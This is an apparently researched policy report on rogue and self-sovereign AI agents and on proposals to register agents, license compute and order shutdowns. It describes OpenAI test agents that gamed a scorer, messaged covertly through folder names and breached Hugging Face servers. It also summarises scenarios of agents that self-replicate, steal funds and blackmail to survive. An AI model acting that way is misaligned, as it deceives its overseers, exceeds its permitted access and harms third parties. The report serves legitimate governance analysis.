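# Rogue AI as a reason for central control of computing power, identity and AI deployment

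## Rogue AI agents and the controls proposed against them

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It browses websites, writes and runs code, sends messages and buys services, choosing each step based on the results of the previous one. Most agents work for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who is responsible for it. A rogue agent acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Some researchers expect that agents will before long cover their own costs and copy themselves from server to server without an owner. People have used this prospect to argue for new public controls, including registers of agents, licences for large amounts of computing power and closer monitoring of online activity. The main objection is that whoever ran such controls would hold a great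 deal of power over everyone else.

### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent runs only while it has model weights, computing power, money and accounts. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Computing power means time on specialised chips, usually in somebody's data centre. Money pays for the chips, and accounts (logins, access keys, a digital wallet) let the agent spend the money and use other people's services.

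Most software costs almost nothing to run one more time, but language models cost more. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this expense the only built-in limit on how far agents could multiply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced one of the strongest models on public sale, lists a price of $8 for every million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and $40 for every million it writes.

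An agent can use a model without holding its weights by sending requests over the internet to a company that runs the model, and that company can cut it off. An agent can also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on whatever machine it manages to rent. In that case the model's developer has no way to cut it off.

### Disobedient, abandoned and self-sovereign agents

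Talk of "rogue AI" often runs together three situations that differ in who owns the agent and who can turn it off.

The first case is an agent that disobeys while running on its owner's machines. It is rogue in the sense that it does things nobody authorised, perhaps without the owner noticing. But the owner can be located and can shut it down.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of design fiction about a technical standard for the year 2035, calls abandoned AI agents "feral". An agent is abandoned when its owner dies, loses the cryptographic key that controls it, or is an online collective whose members have drifted away. On an ordinary rented server, the agent would presumably stop at the first unpaid bill. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, the agent's wallet keeps paying after the owner dies. If the wallet runs out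 of money, the agent freezes, but anyone who tops it up, even decades later, sets the agent going again. The standard is fictional, but Hu and Fangting point to a real system, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents.

A self-sovereign agent pays for its own operation and can move or copy itself between hosts, so no single party can shut it down. It is not necessarily rogue. Ball stresses that some such agents could do lawful, useful work, while a rogue agent may depend entirely on the company whose rules it is breaking. A self-sovereign agent can also have a human beneficiary. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sketch a "taxation" arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet for its running costs and passes part of any surplus to its developer. They expect such arrangements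 to appear before fully independent ones, since developers have a reason to build them.

### Two conditions for persistence

Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, gave the idea its most careful definition. A self-sovereign agent has operational independence (it performs tasks without a human watching in real time), resource autonomy (it acquires and spends enough to keep going without a fixed sponsor), persistence (it can migrate or copy itself, so that one party acting alone would struggle to stop it) and adaptive capability (it changes its tools and strategies when its surroundings change). An agent can acquire these by degrees, over four levels:

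1. Tool-assisted agents carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. Revoke the credentials and the agent stops.
2. Economically self-sustained agents hold their own funds and cover their own costs. They still depend on one host or one account, and closing it disables them however full the wallet.
3. Replication-persistent agents set up new copies of themselves through cloud services and hand over keys, policies and memory. What persists is now a lineage, and any one copy is disposable.
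4. Fully self-sovereign agents also revise their own code and strategies, test the changes, and undo the ones that fail.

Level 2 begins at break-even:

E[R] ≥ C_op

Here R is the agent's revenue over some period, say a week, and E[R] is the revenue it can expect on average. C_op is its operating cost over the same period, the sum of what it spends on running the model, on outside tools, on cloud servers, on transaction fees and on failed attempts. Level 3 begins when copying outpaces removal:

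λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The two lambdas are the rates at which working copies come online and at which hosts, platforms or police take them down. While the first rate is higher, the lineage survives the loss of any one copy.

Both conditions are simplified. The first counts revenue from any source, including fraud, and an agent that steals computing time avoids much of the cost. It also uses an average, so an agent without reserves can fail in a bad week even if it would break even in the long run. The second condition depends on the first, since a copy that cannot pay for its server does not stay online for long. A government or company might try to change each term in the two inequalities by making servers harder to rent, income harder to collect, or copies quicker to find.

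### Whether agents can earn their keep

Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Small mistakes early in a long job spread through the rest of it. Agents that altered their own instructions often got worse at tasks they had previously done well. Hardly anyone had measured revenue and running cost together. One developer reported an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Most of the agents that held wallets at the time relied on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies.

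Qu and colleagues took their main number from the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI agents can complete real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the test has 240 projects from 23 fields, worth over $140,000 in total, or an average of a little under $600 each. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is as good as that of the professional who was paid for the original job. The best agent that Qu and colleagues could cite met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

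That figure was soon out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. By November, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Fable 5.2, with its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

At an average fee of $583, an agent that passes 15.8% of the time can expect to earn about $92 per attempt. It would lose money if it spent the full $150 per project that the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5, though the testers set that cap so that most projects would stay under it. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the expected fee is about $240, which would leave a profit after spending $150. By this rough calculation, an agent spending $150 per attempt would break even at a pass rate of about 26%, which the best public model exceeded some time in the second half of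 2026.

However, this sum overstates how much an agent could earn, because the benchmark supplies the clients. A freelancer who botches six jobs in ten would soon lose their account on a freelance platform, and the better-paid jobs may be the ones that agents fail. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Ball adds that if many agents compete for gig work, they will bid its price down to subsistence level. He expects many of them to turn to crime, which can pay better. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent tuned for revenue may turn to spam and phishing even if nobody designed it to.

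So the first condition looks attainable in narrow lines of work, at least where a human has set up the accounts. That still falls short of a documented case of an agent supporting itself for months without human backing.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented rogue agents so far belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test named ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

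METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Every sandbox got its software packages from one shared store, Artifactory, and on 8 July an agent started a message board there. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents wrote their messages into folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

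Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their messages show that they wrongly believed the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not earned. They therefore tried to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) had given a simpler motive, the theft of test solutions. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text for people to read, so its researchers left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators,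 attributes roughly 5% to the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential files when they processed it, and a related trick soon let agents run their own commands on those servers. The agents ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It later recovered about 17,600 actions from the four-and-a-half-day campaign, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

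It took another week to find out whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said it had gone to the police, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. Its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run as early as 27 June and had decided not to stop the test, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company apparently learned of the outside hack only from Hugging Face's disclosure. On 19 July a new alert inside OpenAI's network prompted a search, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a third party's account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its records also contained the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same third-party account. The two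 companies had to compare their logs to establish this link, even though the agents had made little effort to hide where they came from.

The weights never left OpenAI's machines during the incident. Ball points out that the agents did not copy themselves or try to obtain replacement computing power, so someone could always have switched off the hardware. OpenAI acted within days, halting the test on 20 July and reporting the whole model family shut down by the 23rd, although one overlooked version turned up on the 29th. On the scale that Qu and colleagues propose, these agents were at Level 1, very capable hackers that ran entirely on their sponsor's resources. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose track of what its agents are doing, but much weaker evidence about agents with no owner, because it involved none.

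### Nobody to sue, fine or license

Hugging Face could eventually take its complaint to OpenAI, which could answer questions, repair its systems and, if necessary, pay damages. The law can deal with harmful software in this way because it holds a person or company responsible for it. Qu and colleagues note that courts attribute liability to developers, deployers or operators, and cite a Florida judge who in 2025 let a suit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against a chatbot's makers. Legal tools work less well when an agent has no such party behind it. There is nobody to pay a fine or fear losing a licence and, as Hu and Fangting observe, no operator to subpoena. The problem gets worse as the agent copies itself, because later copies may behave so differently from it that a court could not fairly attribute the harm to whoever launched the original.

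Owners may also choose to make their agents ownerless. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a tax-filing service run by software whose owner nobody can identify. Its income goes untaxed, so it undercuts competitors who pay tax, which gives honest owners a reason to hide their ownership too. Fagan's remedy comes from old property law. If someone can trace the agent to an originator, that person owns it and is responsible for it. If nobody can, it belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, with a public bounty if capture would not otherwise be worthwhile. This remedy assumes that capture is possible, but Hu and Fangting describe agents that generate their keys inside tamper-resistant chips, from which even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them.

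Qu and colleagues consider a narrower fix, which is to give AI agents limited legal personality. A court could then fine the agent itself or freeze its funds, while people who enabled it or profited from it would remain liable too. But Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the underlying protocol. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists being able to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among cryptocurrency's characteristic features. In practice, a freeze would depend on companies such as exchanges and the issuers of currency-backed tokens.

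### Three points of control and two risks

If no one can be held accountable afterwards, the remaining option is to control in advance the things an agent needs. Proposals focus on three of them.

- Computing power. Compute licensing is a rule that large amounts of AI computing power may be bought, rented or used only with official permission. A milder version is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which obliges a business, here a cloud provider, to establish who its customers are before serving them.
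- Identity. Agent registration is a rule that an agent must have a recorded identifier, usually linked to a principal, before it may do certain things, such as open an account or sign a contract.
- Deployment. These rules govern which models a developer may release, with what safeguards, and who must be able to stop them afterwards, the subject of a bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's admission. They can extend to watching what agents do once they are running.

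Enforcing the third point is contentious. Unregistered agents are hard to detect because much of what they do online looks like what people do. Searching for them could therefore turn into pervasive monitoring, the routine collection of data on everyone's online activity, whether or not they are suspected of anything.

The dispute over these measures concerns two risks. Misalignment risk is the risk of serious harm from AI systems that pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. The July incident is an example, and a profit-seeking agent that committed fraud on its own would be another. A criminal whose agent follows orders poses a different problem, even if some of the same controls would catch both. Power-concentration risk is the risk that a government, a company or a small group gains lasting power that others cannot check. A powerful licensing office does not meet this definition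 if courts can overrule it and a legislature can abolish it.

A control may reduce the risk from misaligned AI but increase the risk from concentrated power, so the size of each effect matters. It may also increase the second risk without reducing the first. The July agents ran inside a large, well-known developer, the sort of company that a licensing scheme would presumably approve. A rule that steered computing power towards such companies could add to their power without reducing the risk from misaligned agents running inside them.

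## What lawmakers have proposed since the 2026 incidents

Most of the bills American lawmakers proposed after the July incident apply when a company offers a model to customers or when an agent requests access to another party's service. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

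### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that system in the previous calendar year. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

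The department would have to update both definitions, including these figures, by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and how the developer makes the weights available. But the bill sets no minimum, so the department could presumably extend the law to much smaller companies without new legislation.

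A covered company would need the technical means to stop its model running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The requirement on accounts goes further than the bill's title suggests, because it covers any account that the company or the department identifies as posing a risk of a "covered incident" and also any account that poses a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service.

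A covered incident is any of these:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". One example is a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

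Only the second item sets a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the last one might cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, so a literal reading would produce a great many reports.

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred, since a credible warning of one is not enough. The order must be proportionate, and it can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington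 within 60 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violating the law's ordinary duties and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions.

Under the bill, a court could review the department's shutdown orders, though normally only after the shutdown. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress. The public would learn less, because freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit.

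The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which gives him a place in the party's leadership from January.

### Why the July breach appears to fall outside the bill

*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes Lieu describing the bill as a response to a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". That fairly describes what happened in July, but the bill would probably not have applied to it.

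Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's agents were in the middle of such a test. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, which rules out the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, so only the testing exemption could exclude that model's activity.

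A government lawyer could still argue that the run was not red-teaming. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and nobody controlled the environment once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing fines of millions of dollars a day would argue that this covers the whole run.

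The bill's drafting date helps explain the mismatch. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before the breach became public, so its drafters could not have been responding to the news. They presumably wanted companies to look for dangerous behaviour without having to report everything they found, which is sensible as long as the testing stays inside the laboratory.

Even without the exemption, the bill would have made little difference to this breach, because OpenAI's report would have been due in early August, after the company had told the public and shut the models down.

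### Who must register under the AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* is mainly a consumer-protection and competition bill. U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft on 29 June, before the breach. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee.

The bill would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on any online platform that has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. The agent could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the user. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who sends her own agent to make purchases instead of using Amazon's Alexa. Amazon would have to maintain an interface for outside agents and admit them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory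 terms.

In exchange, the agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. The FTC may accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. Providers don't have to register each running copy of an agent, but "provider" includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves. Somebody who set up a free shopping assistant on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the assistant could use Amazon's interface.

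Registered agents would owe their users duties much like those of a lawyer or financial adviser. They would have to protect the user's data and keep it out of advertising, and could not benefit themselves at the user's expense. They would also have to follow the user's directions, keep real-time records of what they do, and get express permission before passing their authority to another agent. Users could not waive these duties. The FTC could deregister a provider that violated them and, when setting fines, would count each affected user as a separate violation.

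Accounts of the bill differ on whether platforms must keep unregistered agents out. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* states that only registered agents "shall be able to access" large platforms. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the FTC cannot stop platforms from using providers that fail its standards. The June draft partly supports both accounts. Section 3(d) requires an agent's provider to register before using the interface. Under section 3(f), a platform "may" deny access to an agent whose provider has not registered. A platform that let an unregistered agent in would violate neither provision, but the agent's provider would violate section 3(d). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same arrangement in the July bill, in which providers register before they use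 the interface and the FTC can deregister them.

The registration rule also covers only one way for an agent to reach a platform. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that takes over a user's browser and visits the platform as if it were the user. The bill covers only agents that a user has expressly authorised, so an ownerless agent would fall outside its definitions.

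Critics have concentrated on whether the scheme could work for ordinary shoppers. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted as it did, and sees the publication of a discussion draft as a tacit admission of this. She also worries that the registration rule may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine finds no rule for dividing the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised.

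### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a bill in early September that is the mildest of those dealing directly with AI agents. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for government and industry, a year to publish guidance on managing them.

According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the guidance would show organisations how to keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems and check who built and operates each one. It would also explain how to monitor agents in real time for signs that they are stealing data or exceeding their limits, and how to cut off their access at any moment. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face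 breach* that the guidance would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

Sabin reports that most organisations would not have to follow the standards. But companies bidding for new government contracts would have to meet them, and federal agencies would have to build them into their own purchasing and security. This is a common way to spread a technical standard without a general mandate, and it gives no official the power to shut anything down.

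The monitoring would also stay local. A hospital or bank would watch the agents on its own network, as it already watches for viruses, and the bill, as its sponsors describe it, creates no central register. Hugging Face took days to learn whose agents had attacked it, and good logs on both sides might have shortened that time. Logs alone would not have prevented the attack, but an alert based on them might have.

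### Estonia's agent code

Estonia already gives residents a national digital identity, which they use to sign documents and deal with government online. Its government now proposes letting people register an extra code for an AI agent that acts on their behalf. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises reporting by the public broadcaster ERR, the code would be linked to a person and kept in a shared register, so authorities could look up whose agent they were dealing with.

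The first version of the plan allowed both people and companies to register agents, and a person could have several. The government has since narrowed it. Under the new plan, only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, and officials would assess the results before going further. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, says the code would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give the agent an identity of its own.

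Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous in its current form. It urged ministries not to approve the draft. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argues that a secure agent needs, besides a register entry, a way to prove that it is the registered agent and a way to sign that is about as strong as the national ID card. Otherwise, he says, a criminal who took over a weakly protected agent could use whatever authority its owner had given it, and the owner's strong ID card would no longer protect them.

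The State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister's government, was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline. If a country with a mature digital identity system is struggling to register one agent per person, a worldwide register of agents looks a long way off.

### Bills on the most advanced models

Other proposals regulate models before anyone turns them into agents. Warner introduced one of them, S. 5061, alongside his AI AGENT Act. According to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), the bill would require frontier models, the most capable ones, to undergo testing led by the National Security Agency before release. It would also create a public registry of frontier models on the market and a database where companies could voluntarily report safety incidents.

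By December, there were three more ambitious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the least prescriptive of the proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the summer. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. The original version also barred states from adding substantive duties in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws where they protect people more. The revised version would still set no binding federal safety standards.

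The MONITOR Act, proposed by California Democrat Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing scheme for AI models, requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced one.

The SAFE AI Act is so far only a discussion draft, from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. (Warner has an unrelated bill with the same short name, about AI-generated images of sexual abuse.)

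Of all these proposals, the SAFE AI draft comes closest to addressing the July incident. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement and Warner's testing requirement both apply at release, so neither would have covered OpenAI's research model. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators already on site could at least have asked why staff let the test continue after noticing suspicious activity in June. The drawback is that the same arrangement would give the government a permanent view of each company's unreleased work.

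The executive branch has acted ahead of Congress. CyberScoop reports that in June 2026, days after Fable 5 went on public sale, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reportedly because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. It did this even though the administration's own testing programme was voluntary. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The American government therefore already has some ability to hold a model back. A statute could add to that power, but it could also set criteria for its use and a right of appeal.

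### Computing power

The main American proposal on cloud customers is older than any of these bills. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for companies that rent out computing power. American cloud providers would have to find out which customers are foreign, verify their identities, and tell the department when one of them might be training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The department could then restrict the account. It took public comments until the end of April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled one of the two executive orders behind the proposal but left in place the 2021 order on verifying foreign customers. The department had issued no final rule by the middle of 2025.

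Such a rule would be much narrower than compute licensing, since an American customer would need only to establish that they were not foreign.

Bills on chip location are instead meant to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location before a company may export them. The exporter would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere it should not be. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 30 April and now in the Banking Committee, is also meant to control exports of advanced technology to high-risk countries. Neither bill would license the use of chips inside the United States.

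### Binding rules in Europe, China and California

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no separate category for agents, but it covers them as AI systems or through the general-purpose models they run on. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Duties take effect later for systems with uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. These systems must let a human overseer stop them, and most must be listed in an EU database. The database lists products, so it would show that a company sells a recruitment agent but not how many copies are running or for whom.

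China has regulated generative AI services since August 2023. A service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities before it opens to the public. China's cybersecurity law also requires internet companies to check users' real identities for many online services. Together these rules do part of what an agent register would do, by tying the service to a company and the account to a person, but they do not give the agent its own identifier.

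The closest American equivalent is California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It does not give the state power to order a shutdown.

None of these laws or bills would require registration of all AI agents, general licensing of computing power or pervasive monitoring. The debate over central control is largely about those broader measures, which so far are only suggestions.

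| Status | Measure | What it controls | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act | General-purpose models and high-risk systems, with no separate rules for agents | Adopted in 2024; duties phase in |
| Law | China's generative AI measures | Public services: security assessment and algorithm filing | In force since August 2023 |
| Law | California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
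| Law | US export controls | Foreign access to advanced chips and, in June 2026, to two Anthropic models | Commerce Department applies them case by case |
| Proposed | AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and federal shutdown orders | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Proposed | AI AGENT Act | FTC registration for consumer agents' providers; access to large platforms | Senate Commerce Committee |
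| Proposed | Stop Rogue AI Act | Inventories, identity checks and logs, voluntary for most organisations | Brought forward in September 2026 |
| Proposed | Secure AI Development Act | Testing before release; registry of frontier models | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Proposed | FRONTIER Act | Audits and transparency reports | Introduced; under revision |
| Proposed | MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Put forward by early December 2026 |
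| Proposed | SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies; liability; limits on capability growth | Discussion draft |
| Proposed | Estonia's agent code | One voluntary code per person, linked to that person | Draft; no ministry approved it by the deadline |
| Proposed | Cloud know-your-customer rule | Identity of foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024; no final rule by mid-2025 |
| Proposed | Chip Security Act | Location of exported chips | Introduced in May 2025 |
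| Proposed | AI OVERWATCH Act | Exports of advanced technology | Senate Banking Committee |
| Suggested only | Universal agent registration | Every agent, whatever it does and wherever it runs | No bill above |
| Suggested only | General compute licensing | Any purchase, rental or use of large amounts of AI computing power | No bill above |
| Suggested only | Pervasive monitoring to find rogue agents | Everyone's online activity, without prior suspicion | No bill above |

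## The case for central control

The case for central control draws on research about computing power, lawmakers' reactions to the July incident, and an older philosophical argument about dangerous inventions. The argument is roughly that courts can deter only people they can find, and that an agent able to copy itself may do far more damage than the person who launched it could pay for. On this view, governments should act before the harm happens by controlling something every agent needs. Software is too easy to copy, so they should control the machines it runs on.

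### Why punishing harm afterwards may not be enough

Most regulation lets people act and makes them pay if they hurt someone. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes accept this as the normal approach, but make an exception for harm too great for anyone to compensate for. Someone who owns $10,000 can lose at most $10,000, whether they are sued for $1 million or $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to avoid the larger harm.

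Self-copying agents make this mismatch more likely. Suppose someone launches one agent and the number of working copies doubles every week. After ten weeks there would be about 1,000, and the person who paid for the first server might be bankrupt, abroad or unaware of the other copies. Growth would presumably slow as cheap servers and easy income ran out, but by then the damage could already far exceed what one person can repay.

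In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, worry that people could launch a rogue AI agent on purpose. They mention ChaosGPT, an early agent that was told to cause harm but achieved nothing. They argue that a much stronger agent told to "survive and spread" could steal cryptocurrency as North Korea does, put copies of itself in scattered data centres and blackmail people who opposed it. In their worst case, it hijacks humanoid robots and uses them to release bioweapons. They call this a simplified scenario and put no probability on it.

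The harm a model does may also depend little on how widely people use it. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy could design a virus that spreads around the world. They add that a model used only inside a company may be more dangerous than one on sale, because it can more easily reach private code and its own weights. A regulator that watched only the biggest or most sensitive public uses would miss such cases. It would have missed the July incident, in which an unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity.

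### Why computing power looks controllable

To act in advance, governments need something they can control. Model weights are hard to control because anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is much easier to control, for four reasons.

- Governments can detect it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a very large data centre. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity of roughly 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023.
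- Owners can exclude others from it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and computing time that one customer uses is not available to another.
- Officials can measure it. They can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second.
- Few firms make it. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

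These controls could also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. A regulator could in principle monitor those chips without monitoring phones and laptops.

The market shares are several years old, and the advantage may not last. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting countries off from chips gives them a reason to build their own supply chain. Developers also need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, so smaller firms may later be able to train models that today require a giant data centre.

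The bigger difficulty is that these properties belong mostly to large clusters of chips, while a rogue agent may need only a few. Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so it is extremely difficult to find the computers running it. They conclude that governments have to regulate the training of dangerous models as well as their use. That is reasonable for models that nobody has trained yet, but it does nothing about weights that are already public or stolen. For those, Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large, governable data centres to develop defences before the danger spreads to hardware that nobody can govern.

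### Licensing chips and checking cloud customers

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. A company selling them would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Firms with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there, and officials would verify that owners had decommissioned old chips. The chips might also report their location and stop working without regular authorisation.

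Advocates want to control computing power because more of it tends to produce more capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. They expect large states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the aim is to deny them the chips. An AI agent with no owner presumably falls in the same category as terrorists, since it has no territory or population for anyone to threaten.

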